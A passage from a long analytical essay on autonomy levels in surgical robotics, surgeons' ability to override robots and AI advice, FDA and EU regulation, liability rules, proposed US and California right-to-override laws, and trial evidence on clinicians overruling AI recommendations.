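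Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, rate bone milling at level 4 instead. They give laser eye surgery the same rating. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Gumbs and colleagues describe pacemakers and implanted defibrillators as effectively level 5, because these devices act on the patient for years with no clinician involved.

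Amoroso and Tamburrini placed ROBODOC, the TSolution One's predecessor, on the third of the six steps. Lee and colleagues place the newer robot on the fourth step, and Gumbs and colleagues place it on the fifth. Estimates for the whole field vary just as much. In *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021) wrote that most surgical robots were already at level 3, but Lee and colleagues later found only 6% at that level.

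Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups rate different things. Lee and colleagues look mainly at who draws up the plan, while Gumbs and colleagues look at whether a hand or a machine removes the tissue. Lee and colleagues also cover only devices the FDA considers moderate-risk, which excludes the lasers that reshape the cornea.

A claim that surgery has or hasn't reached level 4 is therefore not very informative, including about the override. A pacemaker can work safely without supervision because its task is narrow, while a robot at level 2 can do serious damage with one wrong cut. Lee and colleagues accept that risk depends on the procedure as well as the level. The level matters less to a surgeon than whether the robot follows a program that somebody can inspect beforehand. Gumbs and colleagues acknowledge that the autonomy in their examples is programmed rather than learned.

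### A robot that takes instructions in words

A fixed plan like the knee robot's does not work on soft tissue, which moves as soon as an instrument touches it. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sews pig intestine, therefore replans during the operation. *The Price of Autonomy* (Pasquale, 2024) quotes its developers' 2022 results, in which the robot completed more than 83% of the suturing autonomously. An operator chose among the plans it suggested or approved a new one, and watched for stitches that needed repeating. This still fits Parliament's idea of supervised autonomy, although the surgeon has to approve plans during the operation as well as before it.

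Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, built a robot that has no detailed plan of its movements for a surgeon to approve. SRT-H, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, learned part of a gallbladder removal from demonstrations. It consists of two trained programs, called policies, which work as follows:

1. The high-level policy uses camera images to produce an instruction in words for the next task. It also produces a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that indicates whether the robot needs correcting.
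2. If the flag is off, the low-level policy receives the task instruction. If the flag is on, it receives the corrective instruction instead.
3. The low-level policy turns that instruction into movements of the instruments, and the cycle repeats.

The training data included about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of the same kind and size, contains about 20 hours of recordings. In some demonstrations, according to the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the person collecting the data missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers on purpose and then showed the robot how to recover.

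Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight gallbladders not used in its training. It had to clip and cut the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body, a sequence of 17 tasks. It succeeded on all eight without human help. The Robot Report adds that the robot took longer than a human surgeon but achieved results comparable to an expert's.

This was a major advance over robots that could perform only one short task, since errors accumulate over a long sequence. A robot that completed each task 98% of the time and could not recover from failures would finish all 17 tasks only about 71% of the time. Still, a robot that succeeds eight times out of eight could have a true success rate as low as 69%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The gallbladders were also outside the body, so they did not move with breathing, and an injured artery could not bleed. The robot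 still performed well when the researchers used red dye to imitate blood, but dye does not well up and hide the place where the surgeon needs to put a clip.

### Self-correction and the surgeon's correction

In one recording on the project page, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the high-level policy redirects it to only one. This is self-correction, in which one part of the robot's software detects a mistake and instructs another part to fix it. A surgeon can also correct the robot by speaking, without programming anything or taking hold of the instruments, because the low-level policy already takes instructions in words.

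Nobody intervened in the eight tests, so the 100% success rate is evidence only that the robot can correct itself. It does not show whether a surgeon would notice an error in time, choose the right words and get the robot to move correctly.

Self-correction is also least likely to help with the most dangerous mistakes. If the high-level policy misidentifies the main bile duct as the duct to be cut, it will issue the wrong task and fail to correct it, because both decisions depend on the same error. A surgeon looking at the same image might recognise the anatomy. The surgeon's correction is valuable because it is independent of the software, but it becomes less independent if the surgeon comes to rely on the robot's labels.

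A robot that repairs its own mistakes may make supervision harder. The surgeon will often see an instrument miss, pause and try again successfully, and will learn to wait. When the robot makes an error it won't fix, the first second or two may look the same. A display could help by showing when the correction flag is on, so that the surgeon knows whether the software has detected the problem.

Kim and colleagues would like to use human corrections as training data so that the robot improves over time. That would give surgeons some influence over its future behaviour as well as the current operation. But if a surgeon's correction was mistaken and nobody checked it first, the robot would learn the mistake and repeat it on other patients.

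### From organs on a bench to living animals

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to perform appendectomies in living rabbits. They attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits. A policy trained on these recordings then controlled two robot arms in four other rabbits and completed the operation in three. In each of these three, it controlled the instruments for between 15 and 34 seconds, including 3 to 5 seconds of cutting with electric current. All four animals survived the week of observation that followed.

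The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any moment. The surgeon also pressed a key to set the current phase of the operation for the policy: approaching with the grasper, lifting the appendix, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting. Yee and colleagues had developed software to recognise the phase, but its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time when they used the endoscope from the live-animal operations.

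Because that software failed, the surgeon gained a useful form of control. The keypress is a gate before the cut, in Baum and Laux's sense, as long as the policy follows the phase it receives. A fully automatic version would remove the gate, so the surgeon would have to interrupt a cut instead of authorising it.

Pressing the wrong key could be dangerous, however. In a simulator, the policy completed its approach to the appendix in 81% of runs when it always received the correct phase, but in only 25% when the unreliable software supplied the phase. The share of runs in which an instrument strained too far against its entry port rose from 19% to 50%. A surgeon would presumably make fewer mistakes than that software.

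The system had further safeguards for electric current. The policy had to request current twice in a row with the cutting jaw closed, the system had to be armed, and an interlock controlled by the operator had to permit it. In all three operations, the jaw was closed whenever current flowed.

In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over one arm in an awkward configuration, and a controller that enforces joint limits stopped the arm before the policy could act. A person finished the operation by hand. The only emergency stop Yee and colleagues report in these operations therefore came from software. The surgeon let the other three run without touching the instruments, so the study does not show how well retaking control would have worked.

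The system was also set to abort if an instrument strayed more than 5 millimetres from its pivot point at the entry port. While the policy controlled the arms, the error never exceeded 0.84 millimetres. Every reading above the threshold that day occurred while a person was operating the arms remotely. The comparison is not a fair one, because people may have been making larger or more difficult movements, but it does count against assuming that an operation becomes safer as soon as a person takes over.

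Other recent systems leave more of the work to people. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), a learned policy grasped and stretched the bowel in living pigs while a surgeon worked with another instrument beside it. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a robot that controlled the camera throughout operations on living subjects. The surgeons reported a lower workload than with a human assistant. Camera work is a sensible task to automate early because if the robot points the camera at the wrong place, the surgeon can see the mistake immediately and stop cutting.

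More ambitious results have come from China. Quast's *No Hands on Deck* describes a December 2025 operation in which the Toumai robot removed a living pig's gallbladder and completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt. Another robot, ARISE, injected the eyes of living animals with a 100% success rate. It reduced positioning errors by about 80% compared with injections by hand, so a surgeon who took over would probably be less accurate.

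By contrast, surgeons at a console controlled every movement of the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from living pigs in San Diego in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*. The operations matter for the cost and availability of surgical robots, but they don't show whether a surgeon can supervise an autonomous one.

Evidence from human patients still comes from programmed machines such as the knee robot. In *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) reviewed 220 studies published up to March 2026 and found no report of a robot operating autonomously in a living person with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies used formal verification, evaluation in line with regulation, or methods that explicitly build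 safety limits into the learning.

### Whether a surgeon can intervene in time

In the draft paper *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, who include surgeons, point out that a doctor can often double-check a diagnosis, whereas surgical software guides irreversible actions as they happen. The time a surgeon has to override the software depends on how fast the instrument is moving and how close it is to something it must not touch.

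The controller in the rabbit experiment limited the instruments to 50 millimetres per second. At that speed, an instrument travels 25 millimetres if a surgeon takes half a second to react. During a spoken correction that takes two seconds, it travels 100 millimetres, which is more than most of the distances that matter in an abdomen. Speech is therefore suitable for adjusting a slow approach, but preventing an imminent injury needs a pedal or button.

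The same calculation can set a safe speed. If the instrument is 2 millimetres from an artery and the surgeon needs half a second to stop it, the instrument must move no faster than 4 millimetres per second. A manufacturer could program the robot to slow down near vessels, much as industrial robots slow down when a technician is inside the guarded area. This would work only if the robot had located the vessels correctly. An error about the anatomy could cause it both to cut in the wrong place and to fail to slow down.

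SRT-H's slow pace gives a surgeon more time to notice a misplaced clip. Hospitals will want faster robots, though, because operating theatre time is expensive. Developers should then have to show both that the robot still succeeds at the new speed and that a surgeon can still intervene.

In some steps, harm can occur before the surgeon can react. During laser eye surgery, the patient's eye can jump faster than the surgeon can lift a foot off the pedal, so a tracker follows the eye and pauses the treatment if the eye moves too far. The surgeon can still use the pedal to respond to slower problems, such as a patient becoming distressed. Electric current also burns tissue immediately, so a surgeon who cuts it off after half a second limits the injury but does not prevent it.

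In soft-tissue surgery, stopping the robot may not be enough. A robot that halts after nicking an artery leaves the patient bleeding, and someone has to clamp the vessel quickly. The surgeon therefore needs to be at the controls, with instruments ready and recent practice in using them. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues argue that as a robot's autonomy grows, the surgeon performs less of the operation but has more to oversee. They also expect support staff to remain essential, for instance in positioning the patient. Their argument explains why more oversight is necessary, but it doesn't show that surgeons will be able to provide it, especially if they have only watched during the previous twenty operations and nothing went wrong.

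Combining approval with a stop control, as the knee robot does, could be more reliable here too. For SRT-H's 17 tasks, a surgeon could let the robot grasp and reposition by itself but require approval before it places a clip or makes a cut. This would slow the operation slightly but give the surgeon time to check the anatomy before the steps where a mistake is permanent.

### How the FDA treats surgical robots

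The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. It placed all 49 robots in Lee and colleagues' review in Class II, for moderate risk. Forty-four entered the market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The other five had no suitable predecessor and went through the De Novo process, which assesses a new type of device and lets later devices use it for comparison. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires much stronger evidence.

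These routes do not depend on the level of autonomy. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" on the grounds that a surgeon continuously controls them, but this describes the TSolution One poorly during milling.

Lee and colleagues explain that robots at levels 2 and 3 reduce risk by making the surgeon review and decide on automated actions, so the surgeon is in effect one of the robot's safety features. Yet manufacturers had provided clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at level 3. A robot can also change considerably through a series of small steps, with each version equivalent to the one before, a problem known as predicate creep.

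The rabbit study suggests that robots with learned policies will need better tests than a comparison with recorded operations, because a regulator who relied on the recordings would have preferred the most dangerous version of the policy. As Yee and colleagues allowed more of the policy's vision network to change in training, the policy predicted the surgeons' recorded movements more accurately, but the share of simulator runs with a dangerous strain on the entry port rose from 6% to 69%.

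Lee and colleagues mention speculation that the FDA will put robots at levels 4 and 5 in Class III, and they worry that the cost would keep small companies out. It is also unclear how far the FDA's role extends, because it regulates devices and not the practice of medicine, and a robot that makes surgical decisions might count as practising medicine. Guzman and colleagues would require randomised trials for their strictest tier, which would include any technology that can start an irreversible action independently. This is a better criterion than the level of autonomy because an override stops being useful once an irreversible action has started.

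The FDA can also make a professional's presence a condition of approval. In 2013 it approved Sedasys, a machine that gave patients a sedative and adjusted the dose to their breathing, heart rate and responses. Pasquale reports that the FDA allowed its use only where someone trained in general anaesthesia was immediately available on site for an emergency. A similar condition for a surgical robot could require a surgeon on site who can complete the operation by hand. This would be easier to enforce than a demand for effective oversight, since an inspector can check who was in the building, but it would not ensure that the surgeon was paying attention.

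Software that changes after approval raises another difficulty. The FDA lets manufacturers submit a plan that describes future changes, how they will test each one and what effects they expect. They can then make those changes without a new application. For a robot that learns from surgeons' corrections, such a plan could require the company to test the corrected version before any hospital used it.

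### EU device law and the AI Act

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers surgical robots. Manufacturers generally need an independent assessment before selling any but the lowest-risk devices. The regulation does not define levels of surgical autonomy or adopt Parliament's wording about a surgeon's final decision. For medical devices that are also machines, it applies the more specific safety requirements of machinery law where the relevant hazard exists, so rules such as those on emergency stops can also affect surgical robots.

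Gumbs and colleagues argue that this law assumes a device remains stable, and so cannot govern software that changes after approval. The objection is strongest for a robot that keeps learning in the hospital. But the software of the robots tested so far can be frozen before use, and a manufacturer can seek a new assessment for a substantial change. This is slower than continuous learning, but it allows substantial changes to be assessed before they reach patients. A robot with frozen software can still become less accurate if a hospital buys a different endoscope, as the failure of the rabbit system's phase software shows, so someone has to monitor its performance even if its code never changes.

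The Digital Omnibus moved machinery, but not medical devices, out of the AI Act's direct regime. The Act's oversight duties should therefore apply to high-risk AI in surgical robots from August 2028. In December 2025, however, the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would move medical devices out too.

Manufacturers would then deal mainly with one law and one assessment. But Article 14 would no longer apply directly, and device law has no equivalent list of what an overseer must be able to do. The hospital's duty under Article 26 to choose and support competent overseers would also stop applying to these robots. If legislators make this change, they should add both duties to device law at the same time, preferably with a requirement to test whether surgeons can intervene in time.

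### Who is liable when supervision fails

Pasquale proposes different liability rules for machines that assist a professional and machines that replace one. If a machine assists, he would require an injured patient to prove that its maker was negligent. If it replaces the professional, he would impose strict liability, so the manufacturer, distributor and retailer could owe damages for a preventable injury even if none of them was at fault.

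One of his examples is prescription software. A program that warns a doctor about a dangerous combination of drugs assists the doctor, who may still be liable for ignoring or trusting the warning. A program that blocks the prescription substitutes for the doctor, who is no longer responsible because they cannot override it. Whether the doctor can override the program therefore helps determine who is liable.

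Pasquale thinks American courts have protected manufacturers too much. Under doctrines such as "competent human intervention", the courts have tended to shift liability to whoever was operating a device or merely able to take control of it. He imagines a surgical robot that is supposed to warn the surgeon before a tendon is cut. If the warning fails, he argues, the surgeon who relied on it should not bear all the blame.

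Supervised robots such as the knee robot are hard to classify because they do the surgeon's manual work but leave the surgeon in charge. Pasquale counts a machine under a physician's supervision as complementary, so its maker would face only the negligence standard. This gives a company a reason to add a stop button and name a supervisor even if nobody could use the button in time. Pasquale recognises that manufacturers may want to keep people involved partly to deflect liability. A better test would be whether the surgeon had a usable override at the step that caused the injury.

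Suppose a cutter drifts towards an artery. If the screen clearly showed the drift for ten seconds while the surgeon was looking at a phone, the surgeon was careless, and the maker may also be liable for the drift itself. If the drift took a third of a second, no competent surgeon could have prevented the injury, so the robot was effectively working alone and strict liability is appropriate. The same is true of a registration error that nobody in the room could detect, unless the surgical team caused it by skipping a check.

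A surgeon can also cause harm by intervening. If a false alarm leads the surgeon to stop the robot at a bad moment, the robot's maker should share responsibility for the result. If the surgeon orders a robot that is working correctly to clip the wrong duct, the surgeon is the more obvious defendant, though the patient might argue that a well-designed robot would have refused or asked for confirmation. In both cases, a court should judge the surgeon by what a competent colleague would have done with the same information and only a few seconds to decide, not by whether the robot later turned out to be right.

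The legal scholar Ryan Abbott would apply only negligence to an autonomous machine that is safer than a reasonable person, because he fears that stricter liability would delay machines that save lives. Pasquale, like Berz, worries that a good average can hide harm. A company might omit data on a minority, injure some people in that minority and still meet the standard of the doctors it replaced. Strict liability would give the company a reason to collect the data, since it would have to pay for preventable injuries. To protect useful innovation, Pasquale would accept limits on damages, and public funds or cheap insurance for machines with a clearly good record. He also concedes that strict liability may be too harsh where no human doctor is available.

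The choice between the two standards matters less in the EU, because the revised Product Liability Directive does not require patients to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, whether or not a professional was supervising. Patients still have to prove that the robot was defective, which is difficult if it made a reasonable movement that caused harm.

American law complicates Pasquale's scheme. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most claims under state law that a device was unsafe. Clearance through the 510(k) route generally doesn't block them. If the FDA moved highly autonomous robots to premarket approval, their makers would have to provide better evidence but could face less liability than the makers of simpler robots. Pasquale wants them to face more, so Congress would probably have to change the law.

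In its 2017 resolution, Parliament suggested that liability should depend on how autonomous a robot is and how much instruction people gave it, so that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility (paragraph 56). It isn't obvious who trains a robot like SRT-H. Surgeons record the demonstrations, engineers select them, and the surgeon who corrects the robot during an operation may be supplying data for the next version. It would be unfair to hold that surgeon responsible for an injury to somebody else's patient a year later. The company decides which corrections to use and can test the result, so it should be liable for what the robot learns from them.

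## Clinicians' right to overrule AI recommendations

Most of the AI that nurses and doctors deal with is advisory software with no moving parts. A program flags a patient who may be developing an infection, suggests a diagnosis or drafts an order, and a clinician decides what to do. Clinicians don't need a stop button or quick reflexes to override such a program. But if a hospital disciplines them for departing from its advice, or gives them worse shifts, they may stop overriding it even though the software still allows it.

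Hospitals could discourage surgeons from stopping a robot even when the stop button works. Halting a knee robot uses up operating time, and if a hospital counted each surgeon's stops when it allocated theatre slots, surgeons might avoid using the button. Neither the EU's AI Act nor its Machinery Regulation expressly forbids employers from doing this. American legislators have tried to forbid it for advisory software, and their bills are a useful guide to what a similar rule for robots would need.

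*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a nurse called Susan who spends a week looking for a staff member with the power to override the hospital's AI scheduling system. She finds nobody and works a shift she had asked not to work. During the night she checks AI-written summaries for errors and suggests corrections. Susan is a composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

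At a Senate hearing in October 2025, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, described nurses who could not override a program without permission from a supervisor "three floors away" and workers whose employers had sanctioned them for disagreeing with an algorithm, MeriTalk reported. A hospital could remove the need for permission by changing a setting, but that wouldn't remove the fear of sanctions, which depends on how managers treat staff who disagree.

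### The Right to Override Act

On 9 October 2025, the day of that hearing, Markey introduced S. 2997, the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), with Senator Richard Blumenthal. The bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" an output of clinical decision support software. It covers old rule-based programs that follow fixed clinical guidelines as well as modern AI that learns patterns from data.

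The definition fits some uses of a surgical robot. A surgeon who rejected a cutting plan recommended by trained software would be making a decision contrary to an output. It is less clear whether stopping a moving arm would count, because the bill covers technology that produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, and a movement is none of these. A law for robots would have to explicitly mention stopping them.

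The bill protects anyone with a health care licence, including home health aides and surgeons who operate at a hospital that does not employ them. It also protects insurers' staff who decide in advance whether a plan will pay for a treatment. A reviewer who approved an operation after the insurer's software recommended refusing it would therefore have the same protection as a nurse on a ward.

Employers that use such software would have to adopt and follow a policy ensuring that outputs don't replace the professional's independent judgment. The policy would also have to let professionals override an output "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law, including civil rights law. The bill doesn't set a specific time limit, but a nurse who needs a distant supervisor's permission in an emergency presumably doesn't have a timely override.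 Because overrides depend on what suits the patient, the bill would help Susan correct a faulty summary but probably not change her shift.

Employers would also have to train professionals to use the software, including how and when to override it, how its developers built it, and where it may be biased or unreliable. When to override is the hardest of these to teach, because a list of known weaknesses helps with known errors, but clinicians most need the power to override for errors that nobody has found yet.

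A committee would advise the employer on its policies. It must have at least as many non-managers as managers, include any union that represents the professionals, and meet at least every three months. A nurse who repeatedly dismisses the same false alarm could report it to the committee, which could recommend changing the program. The employer must review the recommendation but may reject it.

The bill restricts the sharing of override data, meaning any record of whether professionals followed the software's outputs. An employer's policy must prohibit sharing such data about a specific professional, or about a group so small that someone could reasonably infer who its members are. Exceptions allow sharing to tell patients about decisions in their care and in legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or any breach of the law. Employers may still review how well the AI performs.

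Finally, an employer may not punish a professional for overriding an output when the policy allows it. Besides dismissal, punishment includes a heavier schedule, a poor performance review, a missed promotion and the loss of a surgeon's right to admit patients. This breadth is sensible because a manager who wants to discourage overrides will seldom do anything as visible as firing someone.

The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for each act of retaliation and up to $769,870 for each repeat violation. These fines would not apply to an employer that merely fails to write a policy or train its staff. The Department of Health and Human Services would handle those failures separately. Professionals could also sue, and a court could award them up to three times their losses, plus between $5,000 and $20,000 for each time they were punished for an override. An arbitration clause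 that the professional signed before the dispute would not keep the case out of court.

The bill applies the burden of proof from an aviation whistleblower law to complaints made to the Department of Labor. The worker has to show that the override contributed to the punishment. The employer then loses unless it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the override. Without such a rule, the ban would be easy to evade, because a hospital usually controls the records and can nearly always find some other fault in an employee's work.

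The bill does not protect a professional against a patient's claim for malpractice or negligence. Doctors who overrule a machine with a better record might keep their jobs, but they would still face the risk of losing a lawsuit, which worried Froomkin and colleagues.

LegiScan's tracking page, *Right to Override Act* (2025), lists three Democratic sponsors and no action since the bill's referral to the Senate health committee. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

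Supporters of Senator Markey's bill argue that clinicians often cannot override AI that may be untested or biased, or face sanctions if they do. *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025), from his office, gives this argument without figures on how often either happens. It also quotes Mary Turner, president of the union National Nurses United, who accuses health care corporations of cutting nursing staff and replacing nurses' judgment with AI to increase profits. Unions have an interest in nurses' jobs, but the bill sets no staffing levels, so a hospital could comply fully while employing fewer nurses.

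### Decisions that states reserve for clinicians

Some states have instead reserved particular decisions for a person. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use software when reviewing treatment requests. The software may approve a request by itself, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. This difference makes sense because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated.

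In Baum and Laux's terms, SB 1120 makes the physician a gate. But the law doesn't prevent the insurer from giving that physician hundreds of proposed denials a day, or from holding it against a physician who rejects too many. The Right to Override Act would at least address the second problem.

State laws on AI in health care have multiplied since then. *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026) includes rules on patients' consent and on bias. California went furthest towards a general right to override but did not fully enact one. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575, both sponsored by the California Nurses Association. According to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for. The other two would have protected health care workers.

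AB 1979 requires health facilities to take reasonable steps so that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgment when software informs a patient's care. "Reasonable steps" could include a ban on punishing clinicians who override the software, but the phrase doesn't require hospitals to adopt one. The law also bars AI from independently performing work that state law reserves for licence holders. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences supported an earlier version, according to its *Bill Analysis* (2026).

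California's AB 2575 would have supplied that ban. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575* (2026) records the argument of the bill's author, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, that employers press health workers to defer to AI and that the workers then risk the blame when its advice fails. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), therefore forbids retaliation "based solely on" a worker's override of an output or reliance on one, while the federal bill protects only overrides. California's version is fairer, because a nurse who has to decide quickly shouldn't have to work out which choice is safer for her job.

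But the word "solely" weakens an employment law. A manager who disliked a nurse's override could also cite the nurse's late arrival, and the punishment would no longer be based only on the override. The federal bill's burden of proof would make that excuse much harder to use.

Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions of clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. The legislature had tried to prevent this with a final text that requires the Commissioner to decide only whether the employer retaliated, not whether the worker met the standard of care. But the two questions are hard to separate. If a hospital says it suspended a nurse for poor care and not for the override, the Commissioner needs some idea of whether the care was poor. Adding a panel of clinicians to advise on that point would have been a smaller change than a veto.

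The vetoed bill, AB 2575, would also have abolished a defence used when a patient sues the company that made a program or the hospital that chose it. The defendant may argue that a clinician's failure to override the output was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the chain of responsibility. Under the bill, a court could still have divided the blame among everyone at fault. California already forbids defendants to argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so the two rules together would have stopped them from shifting the whole blame to either the machine or the clinician. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), by Azra Bihorac, points out that the governor's message doesn't discuss this provision.

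Other proposals would remove the clinician. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a bill in the House of Representatives that would let AI qualify as a practitioner and prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model state law that goes further. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the law would license companies to diagnose and treat patients through AI without human supervision of each case. No clinician would then be there to overrule the AI. A company would get a provisional licence for two years, and a full one once its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. Earlier versions introduced in Idaho and Iowa in 2026 did not pass.

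### Whether clinicians' overrides improve care

People who argue for protecting overrides usually assume that a clinician who disagrees with the software is probably right. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the nurses' leader Sandy Reding calls nurses "the last line of defense" and says they catch errors every day. Nobody disputes that nurses catch some errors, but to know whether overrides help overall, researchers also have to count the correct recommendations that clinicians reject.

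*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's contribution and then made the final decision, the arrangement that a right to override protects.

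On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One research team's experiments illustrate both outcomes. It used the same interface, and an AI with the same accuracy, for different tasks:

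| Task | People alone | AI alone | Person decides after seeing the AI's answer | Gain or loss against always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 points |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |

The last column shows the net effect of people's departures from the AI's answer. They corrected many more errors than they introduced with the birds, but introduced more than they corrected with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a right to override is most useful where professionals are still better than the machine, as the numerical example of an improving machine also implied.

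Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems only, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. People have therefore not become better at deciding when to overrule AI, even though AI has improved greatly.

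The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. The link may not be causal, because experiments that divide the work also differ from the others in other ways. If dividing the work does improve results, a hospital might help patients more by deciding which judgments nurses should make than by letting them second-guess every AI output.

Averages like these include many cases in which the advice was good, but an override matters most when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicious findings. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the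 next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The readers also rejected some correct suggestions. The program got 70% of the last 40 mammograms right. At these rates, the inexperienced readers would have got about 62% right and the very experienced about 71%. The inexperienced readers would therefore have done better by always following the program, and the very experienced gained almost nothing from being free to disagree. No hospital should buy a program this inaccurate, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice, but they do show that the power to override achieves little if the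 clinician has learned to trust the program.

Studies of diagnosis from written cases found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than decisions made without AI advice. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all been trained in using AI. All could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but for half of them the researchers had put deliberate errors in the advice on three cases. That half scored 73% on average, and the other half scored 85%. The Right to Override Act relies partly on training to make overrides work, but training did not stop the wrong advice from lowering these physicians' scores.

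Doctors can also make worse decisions when they rely too little on good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those with only the usual reference sources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without access to it. Some physicians may have asked the model poor questions, and others may have preferred their own first diagnosis. In either case, leaving the decision with the doctor lost most of the improvement the model could have provided.

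Newer trials have found somewhat more benefit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a report of a randomised simulation, cites one trial that found a modest improvement and others that suggest larger gains when doctors have training or work with the model in a more structured way. The system in the simulation made suggestions aloud while the doctor was still questioning the patient, and the report also found signs of overreliance. An early suggestion could be especially hard to override because it can influence which questions the doctor asks, and therefore what evidence against it comes up.

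Explanations of the program's reasoning might help a doctor spot its mistakes, but the evidence conflicts. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024, but found a larger benefit over people alone in 2026. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. This and the 2026 finding could both be true. An explanation that makes all advice more persuasive raises the average score when most of the advice is right, but also makes the errors harder to resist.

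These results count against the view that clinicians' overrides improve care in general. But the experiments leave out much of what a clinician knows. A written case or an image gives the doctor and the program roughly the same information. On a ward, a nurse can see that a patient has turned grey, or that an alarming blood pressure reading came from a loose cuff. Her overrides are likely to be better than those of a radiologist looking at a single image, although none of these trials of physicians followed real patients to test this.

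Local knowledge of this kind can make a right to override worth having even if the average override is a mistake. Hospitals could encourage clinicians to use this knowledge by asking for a short reason with each override, such as "faulty reading" or "patient refuses". The reason should take seconds to give and go to whoever maintains the software, so that clinicians are not discouraged from overriding.

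### Losing the skill to disagree

Clinicians might also become worse at spotting errors the longer they work with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after.

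These were experienced doctors, and a fall of six points, about a fifth of the original rate, is large for so short a time. But the study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors or patients. The patients may have differed between the periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. The study covered 1,443 patients, and the fall could plausibly be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5.

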